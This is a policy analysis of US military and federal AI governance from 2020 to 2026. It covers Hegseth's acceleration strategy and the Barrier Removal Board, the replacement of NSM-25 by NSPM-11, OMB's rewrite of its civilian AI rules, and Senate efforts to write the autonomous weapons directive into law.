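| 8 February 2026 | Services, commands and agencies each name at least three projects to follow the flagship ones |
| 10 March | They submit plans for hiring AI staff |
| 9 April | The CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity", a main criterion for buying AI |
| 8 July | Standard "any lawful use" language goes into every contract for AI services |
| 9 July | The flagship projects give their first demonstrations |
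| 30 days after each public release | The newest commercial models reach the troops |

None of these tasks is a safety test, unless the objectivity benchmarks count as one. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed the July date for demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

Hegseth dealt with responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading calling for less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. In a speech on 12 January, quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026), he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

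Truthfulness in the new definition overlaps with the old principles on bias and reliability, but the definition doesn't cover traceability or the ability to switch a system off, which the fifth principle requires. If a lawyer judged it legal to launch a drone that nobody could recall, the drone could meet Hegseth's definition but fail the fifth principle.

The "any lawful use" clause targets the conditions AI companies attach to their products, and the dispute with Anthropic arose because the company would not drop two of its limits. A vendor that accepts the clause lets the Pentagon use its model for anything the law allows, and American law forbids little about autonomous weapons in particular. A use that breaks only a Pentagon policy is arguably still lawful, in which case the vendor could not object to it under the contract. The law article *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) points out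 that the clause moves the job of managing risk from the company to the government.

### Which rules the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth also ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by Congress in law, and can escalate other obstacles for quick resolution. The "blockers" he listed include testing and certification, contracting, and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network.

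Suppose the Army installs new target-recognition software in a drone and wants to send it to a unit next month. Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to repeat earlier tests after a software change. That requirement is policy, so the Board can apparently waive it at its next meeting. But if an act of Congress requires a realistic field trial before the Army buys the drone in quantity, the Board cannot waive the trial. It can take the problem to the Deputy Secretary, who cannot excuse the trial either unless the act provides for a waiver. Otherwise, the Army must hold the trial or persuade Congress to change the law. Whether the Pentagon can waive a test therefore depends on who required it, even though the two tests might be equally good at catching a fault.

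The Board's power, read literally, might extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons. Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive that review, and only in urgent cases. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this specific clause overrides the Board's general power. There is no public evidence that the Board has tried to use its power this way.

The memorandum sets no end date for the Board's waivers. It does not require the Board to give reasons, tell Congress or replace a waived rule with another safeguard. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum does not mention such replacements, known as compensating controls. For the drone, one might be an order to keep a person approving every shot until engineers had finished the tests.

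Much AI policy is now set by statute, which the Board cannot waive. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, several of which require the Pentagon to write standards or set up oversight bodies, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). But officials can still fail to carry out a duty that they cannot waive. Kane and Chaudhry give three examples from the act: a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing it. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

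### What became of the principles

No known order cancels or replaces the 2020 principles, and Hegseth's memorandum does not mention them. In July 2026 CDAO's official web page *Pathway to AI Readiness* still included a question for staff about how they ensured that their systems complied with the principles. In October GAO still described responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing them.

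The toolkit has changed slightly. In February 2026, the page for CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August, CDAO had renamed it the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, and the page offered help with "potential risks". In both versions, CDAO promises alignment with the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so it kept the reference to the principles when it updated the department's name.

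These edits are consistent with Hegseth's instruction in the January memorandum that the CDAO bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directions. The principles rest on an earlier secretary's memorandum, so a programme manager would presumably follow the newer one where the two conflict. The principles formally survive with their wording intact, but they now rank below a strategy with different priorities. They may have lasted partly because they are so general. A rule with no pass mark and no approving official seldom stops a project, so there is little reason to cancel it.

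The CDAO had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts as of February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI at the time. The services do most of the hands-on work of checking these, but they rely on guidance and tools that the three staff were responsible for. Kane and Chaudhry report that the team began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office.

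Some of the decline began before President Trump took office. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). During the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's role and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to do both.

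Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. The Under Secretary also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so one official is responsible both for the office that looks after the principles and for removing obstacles to speed.

In autumn 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only its head and his deputy. Outsiders can no longer look up who, if anyone, is in charge of responsible AI.

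### Counter-drone weapons and the new command

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the purchase and use of counter-drone weapons at bases and other sites in the United States. It covers radio-frequency permissions, network approvals and safety reviews (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Some of the changes reduce safety little. For example, a central task force will keep shared hazard assessments so that each service doesn't have to start from scratch.

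Other changes put pressure on the reviewers. In a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The reviews remain compulsory, but a refusal is now recorded as a risk. Vincent describes no similar record for reviewers who approve a weapon too quickly.

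Hegseth wrote in both versions that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. That phrase fits every safeguard that exists only as Pentagon policy, including the ethics principles and Directive 3000.09.

Two days after signing the first version, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants it to link troops directly with entrepreneurs and to move money and decisions closer to front-line units. This might speed up responses to new enemy tactics, but it could also make central review harder, because Pentagon reviewers can examine one large programme more easily than many small purchases.

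Hegseth cannot create the command alone, because a new unified combatant command needs a statute. By 4 December, his planners were to send guidance to the whole force and direct the services on new career fields in robotics. They have until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy weapons and act like a service, according to Vincent. The memorandum that gives these dates describes the command's mission as already approved. Congress can still refuse the legislation, but by the time it does, the services may have begun reorganising around the command.

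### Whether slow approval costs lives

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. In his January speech he called the present pace "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences" and contrasted a "peacetime science fair" with rivals' wartime arms race. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks and the American defence against them takes a year to approve, soldiers may die in the meantime. By the same argument, delay weakens deterrence, because a rival has less to fear from a force that gets each new technology late.

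Kane and Chaudhry report that a single network approval can take 12 to 18 months, although the models awaiting approval may change every few weeks. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting an approval in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, but both think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

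They object that network approval and performance testing check different things. They would happily make network approval provisional, since it covers only whether software endangers the network it runs on. Performance testing shows whether the software works and how it fails, but the Pentagon lacks the people and methods to do it, and waiving a test does not supply them. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, date from 2024, when it correctly identified 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe today's system. Yet in the war with Iran, American forces used Maven and the AI model Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and there is no public count of how many were correct.

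Kane and Chaudhry also cite the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The example supports their argument less well than they suggest, because the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the deaths show that testing is not enough. A later inquiry found that operators had no way to question the system's output. That fault relates more to the principles on traceability and control than to the one on testing.

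Hegseth's case is convincing for network approvals and radio frequencies, where much of the delay is repeated paperwork. It is weaker for performance tests, because a weapon that fires on the wrong target can also kill people, and a test may be the only way to find the fault before soldiers depend on the weapon. The Pentagon itself used to reject the idea that it had to choose between speed and care. Its 2022 plan treated responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by building trust, and in September 2025 Johnson (2025), the head of the responsible-AI team, was still presenting the team's work under the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

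Better figures could help settle the dispute. In January Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how quickly AI systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but he did not specifically ask for error rates or a count of mistaken strikes.

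## Presidential and budget-office AI rules, 2023 to 2026

The White House also writes AI rules for the whole federal government, and these outrank the Pentagon's own policies. President Biden began two sets of rules, one for AI in national security and one for ordinary government work, with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and by June 2026 his administration had replaced both sets.

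| Rule | Issued | Ended | Time in force | Deadline for agencies to apply its risk practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Nearly 15 months | None of its own |
| M-24-10 (ordinary government work) | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | One year | 1 December 2024 |
| NSM-25 and its framework (national security) | 24 October 2024 | 5 June 2026 | 19 months | 22 April 2025 |
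| M-25-21 (replaced M-24-10) | 3 April 2025 | Still in force | 20 months so far | 3 April 2026 |
| NSPM-11 (replaced NSM-25) | 5 June 2026 | Still in force | Six months so far | No list of practices yet |

Agencies get time to prepare before such rules bind them, so a short-lived rule can be non-binding for most of its existence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the practices in M-24-10 from December 2024 and cancelled them four months later. It then gave agencies a year to show that they were following the replacement practices.

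Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that revoking the executive order did not cancel the documents officials had already issued under it. The new administration had to deal with them separately. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered OMB to revise M-24-10, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), and OMB replaced it ten weeks later. He left NSM-25 in force for the first 16 months of his term, so Biden's national security rules lasted longer than both the order behind them and M-24-10, their civilian counterpart.

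### What the 2024 framework prohibited

Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) to carry out an instruction in the executive order, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing the risks, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The memorandum committed the government in general terms to protecting human rights, privacy and safety. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the specific restrictions.

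The framework applied to AI in "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. It banned nine uses, some outright and others unless agencies met certain conditions. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight.

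Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the risks against the benefits, test the system in a realistic setting, and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency also had to train operators, guard against overreliance on the system, and make specific people accountable for decisions.

The framework left AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It mattered for weapons mainly because it covered the software that planners use before a strike. For example, a planner considering an attack on an arms depot next to a block of flats might use an AI system to estimate how many civilians are likely to be inside. The framework prohibited that use unless engineers had rigorously tested the system for it and trained staff were responsible for the estimate.

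An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year at a time after finding in writing that following it would increase the risks, critically obstruct operations or gravely damage national security. The officer had to report the waiver to the head of the department and the President's national security adviser within three days. Each year the Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers it had granted, a disclosure that Directive 3000.09 has never required. The waivers covered only the minimum practices, so the framework did not expressly allow any official to waive a prohibition.

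The prohibitions were narrow. They applied only to AI used "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, and two of them banned only conduct that was already unlawful. The framework was also easy to amend, since a committee of deputy-level officials at the National Security Council could update it. Part of its high-impact list referred to an appendix of M-24-10, so for its last 14 months the framework depended on a list that OMB had cancelled.

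### What NSPM-11 kept and dropped

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. The White House put the new prohibitions in a single paragraph on accountability and kept none of the nine from 2024 word for word.

| Prohibited in 2024 | Nearest text in NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people solely for exercising protected rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | Reworded, probably weaker |
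| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | No using AI to "censor free speech" | Speech reworded, right to a lawyer dropped |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits | General duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties | Dropped as a separate ban |
| Inferring people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None | Dropped |
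| Inferring race, religion, politics or similar traits from biometrics alone | None | Dropped |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff | General duty to test AI | Dropped as a separate ban |
| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | None | Dropped |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI without a warning to readers | None | Dropped |
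| Removing the human "in the loop" from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons | None | Dropped here, though other rules on nuclear launch exist |

NSPM-11 adds one prohibition, on AI that embeds "ideological bias", but does not define the term. It also omits the framework's references to international humanitarian law and to the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the framework had required military users to follow. The law of war binds American forces regardless, but the declaration is a political commitment, so it depends more on documents like these.

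The bans that survive mostly cover things the law already forbids, such as censoring protected speech and conducting unlawful surveillance. The bans that disappeared altogether, such as those on inferring emotions and on letting AI settle immigration cases, seem to have depended more on policy than on law.

NSPM-11's rewording also changes which surveillance is prohibited. Suppose an intelligence agency wants software to list everyone who attended a peaceful protest. The framework banned this if attendance was the agency's only reason for tracking them. Under NSPM-11, an objector would have to show that the list is unlawful or that nobody with the proper authority approved it. On free speech, the new text is arguably stricter because it drops the qualifier "unlawfully" from the ban on censorship.

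For the planner with the arms depot, the safeguards are now more general. AI systems must still be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them. But NSPM-11 does not require trained staff to take responsibility for casualty estimates. It does make commanders accountable, but for obligations concerning speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The law of war still requires commanders to consider civilian harm from the attack as a whole, but it does not specify how to check a computer's estimate.

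### The gap before a replacement

Trump's rescission took effect immediately, but the replacement was not due until 90 days later, on 3 September 2026. He ordered the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, to write it with the director of OMB. A search of public sources up to 5 December found no report that they had issued it. They may have issued it secretly, and a classified annex to NSPM-11 was due the same day.

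Every federal use of AI once fell under either the 2024 framework or OMB's memorandum. OMB's current memorandum still excludes national security systems. Now that the framework is gone, no known public document lists prohibited or high-impact uses for those systems across the government.

Individual agencies may still have their own rules. The White House ordered them to update their policies once the new guidance arrives, which suggests that existing policies stay in force until then. However, NSPM-11 also cancels guidance "associated" with NSM-25 without naming any of it. That phrase must cover the framework, but it is less clear whether it covers the rules agencies wrote to implement the framework.

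The rescission may also have expanded what the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive. The board can waive requirements not set by statute, but it cannot ordinarily excuse the department from a President's rules. While the framework was in force, waiving one of its tests required a finding by the chief AI officer and a report to the White House. Those steps no longer apply, unless the unpublished replacement restores them.

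The replacement policy could be fairly strict. Trump asked for it to be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's civilian rules, so it might bring back impact assessments and published waivers. He also ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods and a risk-management strategy to the White House by 3 October. These may become public only after the White House reviews them.

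### Whether NSPM-11 removes guardrails

The White House and the privacy group EPIC disagree about whether NSPM-11 contains a framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as a new framework for giving troops and intelligence staff advanced AI while ensuring responsible use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that it offers "no such framework" to protect rights. The memorandum does have four general policies, on adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. EPIC complains that agencies get little help in putting them into practice, whereas the 2024 document listed the forbidden uses and the steps to take before risky ones.

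EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy and civil liberties, because the Constitution protects many noncitizens too. The wording is careless at best. But NSPM-11 separately requires AI use to respect constitutional protections, without limiting them to citizens, and a President could not remove those protections by memorandum. The greater danger is that officials will write their detailed rules with only citizens in mind.

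Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. Writing separately, each approves of much of the memorandum. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, finds "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy behind the White House's rhetoric. He notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. His main doubt is about implementation, because an accountability framework works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he thinks this White House has spent 18 months showing that it recognises no limits on executive power.

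Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, sees the memorandum as an attempt to make commercial AI trustworthy enough to depend on. He considers its standard precise, and its definitions are clear. "Controllability", for instance, means being able to monitor and correct a system. But like the Pentagon's ethics principles, the memorandum sets no pass mark and names no approving official. Nguyen thinks the government will need independent evaluation, a test range and skilled staff before it can verify compliance.

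He also argues that Congress should decide where the limits lie, rather than the AI company, the executive branch or the courts. He wants Congress to codify the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the accountability rules and the updated weapons directive. A statute banning "unlawful" surveillance would add little by itself, because other laws determine what is unlawful. To make the ban firmer, Congress would have to describe the surveillance it wants to stop.

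In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco also welcomed the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Horowitz is right that the general aims continued, but EPIC is right about the specific rules, which are what a lawyer or an auditor can apply to a particular system. It is harder to judge how much protection the rescission removed in practice, because there is little public evidence of how closely agencies followed the framework while it was in force.

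### How OMB rewrote the civilian rules

The civilian rules proved more durable. OMB replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). The new title emphasizes speed, but much of the old structure remains.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
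|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", with extra duties for rights | One category, "high-impact" |
| Before use | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation | Impact assessment, testing, independent review, signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| During use | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" |
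| Discrimination | Measure whether AI works worse for some groups; fix harmful disparities | Describe data on protected groups; plan for any unlawful discrimination the agency expects |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human reconsideration and an opt-out, with exceptions | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
| Listed use that an agency considers low-risk | Chief AI officer decides after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
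| Waivers | Chief AI officer gives written reasons, reports to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary | The same |
| Real-world pilot projects | No exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

Both memoranda cover the Pentagon's ordinary systems, such as software that a military hospital uses to decide which patients see a specialist first. Under M-24-10, the hospital would have had to check whether the software served some groups of patients worse than others, tell patients when the software counted against them, and, where practicable, let them choose a human decision instead. Under M-25-21, it must still test the software, have an official sign to accept the risk, and offer an appeal when appropriate, but it no longer has to notify those patients or let them opt out.

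The waiver rule is nearly identical in the two texts, but an official who finds a safeguard inconvenient now has easier options than a waiver. One is to call the project a pilot, since M-25-21 puts no figure on "limited scale and duration". Another is to decide that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact, which only the chief AI officer could do in 2024. Agencies must still publish summaries of such decisions, which gives outsiders some chance of spotting abuse.

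M-25-21 lists attacks and active defence that could seriously injure people among the AI uses it presumes to be high-impact. Military weapons are generally exempt as national security systems, but the provision could apply to a civilian agency that uses force, such as a police service with an armed robot.

### Whether statute explains what survived

Two statutes support the civilian rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on AI. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of that year's NDAA, requires agencies to list their uses of AI. OMB indicates in its footnotes which duties are based on these acts, so readers can check whether duties with legal backing were more likely to survive.

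OMB ties four main duties to specific requirements in the two acts:

- OMB itself must issue guidance.
- Agencies must publish a plan for following it, and renew the plan every two years until 2036.
- Most agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses.
- OMB must issue guidance on AI contracts.

All four remained in place after the change of administration. The paragraph on compliance plans is almost the same in both memoranda, including the 2036 end date.

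The provisions that disappeared, including the opt-out and the notice of adverse decisions, had no specific statutory backing in the 2024 text. Several that survived also lack it. OMB cites no provision of either act that specifically requires chief AI officers, testing before use or published waivers. It bases these requirements mainly on executive orders and its own authority, so a later director could presumably drop them without violating either act. In this case, statutory backing seems to have been enough to keep a duty in place, but it was not necessary.

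Trump's own record helps explain why other AI duties survived the change of administration. According to Brookings, two executive orders from his first term had already called for trustworthy AI, with risk-based principles and agency inventories. OMB cites one of them, Executive Order 13960 of 2020, throughout M-25-21. Trump could therefore keep those duties without endorsing Biden's policies. The inventories might have survived even without the 2022 act, and a single change of administration is not enough to separate the effect of the law from that of the President's preferences.

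Trump could cancel Biden's national security prohibitions on AI in one line, but this is weaker evidence for statute than it first seems. The national security rules also differ from those for medical software in secrecy and subject matter, and his administration was keener to remove obstacles to military AI than to medical software.

The law also left OMB largely free to decide what the guidance contained. An agency must publish a plan for following OMB's memorandum, but if OMB shortens the memorandum, the plan has less to cover. For example, OMB still describes mitigating unlawful discrimination as an aim consistent with the AI in Government Act, but it removed the explicit requirement to measure disparities between groups, a test that would have shown whether an agency was meeting that aim.

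### How well agencies comply

Agencies' published plans give only partial evidence of compliance. In September 2024 the Department of the Interior (2024) described an AI governance board and a sub-group that would include lawyers and civil-rights staff and develop policies and best practices. The plan shows that the department completed the paperwork for M-24-10, but not that anyone tested a particular system. OMB replaced the memorandum about seven months later.

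There seem to be no public government-wide figures on how many high-impact systems met the April 2026 deadline. Some failures to meet it may come from confusion more than resistance. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to combine the growing body of AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, especially when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. The federation describes M-25-21 as the more flexible of the two models, leaving more to individual agencies.

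Even less information is available about the Pentagon, which does not have to publish an inventory of individual AI uses. OMB's M-24-10 partly made up for this by requiring departments with unlisted uses to release yearly totals, including how many uses affected rights or safety and whether they followed the minimum practices. M-25-21 has no such requirement. The totals would have excluded weapons and other national security systems, but they would have shown how well the Pentagon followed AI rules where secrecy was a weaker excuse.

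## Congress and the autonomous weapons directive: notification laws and the attempt to codify it

Congress has dealt with Directive 3000.09 mainly by asking the Pentagon to report on it. Between 2023 and 2025 it passed three laws that require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it changes the directive, approves or deploys a lethal autonomous weapon, or grants a waiver, but none of these laws forbids those actions.

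In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further and approved a framework that would write much of the directive into permanent law. House and Senate negotiators had a final defence bill by 8 December, but Congress had not yet passed it, and it is unconfirmed whether the bill includes the framework.

### What the Pentagon must already tell Congress

| Law | What the committees receive | Deadline | Expiry |
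|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA, section 251 | A briefing on any modification of the directive and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change | None in the text |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | A report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year | Not confirmed |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver, with the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver | None in the text |

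The briefing rule seems to have begun with Andy Kim, then a Democratic representative from New Jersey, who proposed it in a House subcommittee in June 2023 (*Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1*, 2023). It became law on 22 December 2023, according to *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon had last rewritten the directive eleven months earlier, so the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026 would be the first to trigger a briefing. The 30-day period for briefing Congress starts only when the Pentagon changes the directive, so missing the September deadline did not trigger it.

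Section 251 applies to changes to Directive 3000.09, while the waiver law also covers "any successor directive". If the Secretary cancelled the directive and issued a replacement under another number, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Section 251 did not apply because nobody had modified Directive 3000.09. The argument is weak, since cancelling a directive changes it more than any amendment could, but the waiver law's wording avoids the problem.

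Congress required the yearly report because the Pentagon had been silent about its reviews. DefenseScoop described that silence in *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) and *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). Congress has since expanded the report to also cover legal reviews.

It did so in the same section that created the waiver notice, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The notice requirement is now part of title 10, the permanent code of military law, as section 130g. (Congress accidentally created two sections with that number, according to a footnote in the *U.S. Code*.)

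If the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for a new drone on 1 March, the Pentagon has until 31 March to notify the committees, and by then a unit may have been using the drone for four weeks. Congress could then hold a hearing or cut off money, but this law gives it no power to stop the waiver.

Some ways of avoiding senior review may not require a notice. The law covers waivers "under" the directive. If the Barrier Removal Board used Hegseth's January memorandum to excuse a weapon from review, a lawyer could argue that the directive's waiver clause, and therefore the notice law, did not apply. Officials who classify a weapon as semi-autonomous don't need a waiver.

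It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has delivered the yearly reports or sent any waiver notices. The briefing and waiver laws require it to inform the committees, not the public, so outsiders cannot infer much from the lack of published documents. There may have been no waivers, or the notices may be in committee files. A waiver notice must be unclassified except for an optional classified annex, so publishing at least a yearly count should not be difficult.

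Neither of those two laws sets a penalty for failing to comply, but Congress can press officials who ignore it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, points out that the Senate's latest defence bill restricts travel by some officials until they meet set objectives.

### Where the Senate framework came from

Two Democratic bills supplied most of the text. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. On 8 June Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, his counterpart for defence spending, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The committee finished work on its defence bill two days later.

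Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the framework. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributed it to an amendment by Kelly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The wording of the three bills supports the second account. The reviews, testing rules and prohibitions follow the Coons-Reed bill almost line by line. The design requirements, the training rules, the incident repository and the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" come from Kelly.

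Other Democrats, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, also introduced proposals. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

The committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite the AI provisions, citing its $1.15 trillion cost. Under his amendment, the Pentagon could still rewrite the directive, so Small Wars Journal overstated the amendment's effect when it suggested that it would effectively override Trump's order. But a rewritten directive could not excuse anyone from a duty that Congress had put into law.

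### What the framework would add

The framework, section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would add a new section 4577 to title 10. It combines most of the kinds of statute Congress can write: a statement of policy, codified procedures, three prohibitions and a yearly report until January 2037.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate framework | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | Same phrase, plus two risk levels and "ultimate human responsibility" | Both bills |
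| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development | Coons-Reed |
| Who reviews | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary or a designee, who consults the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Coons-Reed, altered in committee |
| Life of an approval | No fixed limit; new review after substantial changes | Three years | Coons-Reed |
| AI that helps choose targets | Not clearly covered | Covered when used in lethal targeting | Coons-Reed, narrowed in committee |
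| Records of how the weapon chose its targets | No specific duty | Enough for a later review of each engagement | Kelly |
| Accidents and near misses | No central record | Pentagon-wide repository | Kelly |
| Waiver of senior review | Allowed for urgent military need | No waiver clause, but a broad passage on crises and war | Committee |

Under the directive, engineers can build and test a prototype of the Army's swarm, which searches a valley for missile launchers, before any senior official looks at the idea. The framework would require the first review before the decision to build a prototype. Because a malfunction could kill people, the swarm would fall into Level 2, the higher risk class, and would have to meet every testing requirement in full. The Army would have to keep data on why each drone picked its target and train operators to identify targets by hand in case the swarm became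 unreliable. Approval would lapse after three years.

The framework would also require older weapons to be verified under the new law, whether they had passed the directive's review or been exempt from it, unless a statutory exception applied. This could create a large backlog if the Pentagon has rarely used senior review.

The extension to software is probably the most important addition. The framework covers AI that helps to find or confirm a target, or to decide whether or how to attack it, even if a person selects the target. That would include the kind of tool Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the directive to cover, but not every program that sorts satellite images. If AI helped to confirm the Iranian girls' school as a military target, the framework would have required officials to review and test that AI beforehand.

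The military would have to send Kelly's repository reports of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which AI selected the wrong target, even if nobody fired. The repository follows the example of aviation, where safety reporting systems let investigators find a recurring fault before it causes a crash. Operators could also report their doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The committee left out Kelly's twice-yearly classified briefing to Congress on the repository's findings, so lawmakers would depend on the framework's general yearly report.

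The framework would also put most of the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles into law. Its five general duties follow the five principles in order and often word for word, except that in the second the senators call for "deliberate steps" to ensure accuracy, where the Pentagon promised "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias. Coons and Reed had already made this substitution, which perhaps helped their text win Republican support. This part of the framework would greatly strengthen the principles' legal position for the weapons and software it covers.

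### What the framework would loosen or leave open

The Arms Control Association describes the framework as codifying the directive's review process, but the statutory version is weaker in one respect. It requires only one approval at each stage instead of three. That approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, or from anyone the Secretary designates instead. Coons and Reed had not allowed for a designee. The Pentagon could drop two of the directive's three reviewers without breaking the law.

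The framework would still set no minimum for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two levels it uses to define the phrase measure how dangerous a malfunction would be and don't specify what a person must do before a weapon fires. The new standard of "ultimate human responsibility" is more informative because it refers to a person's ability to understand the setting, supervise the weapon and stop it, but it applies only "when appropriate given system design".

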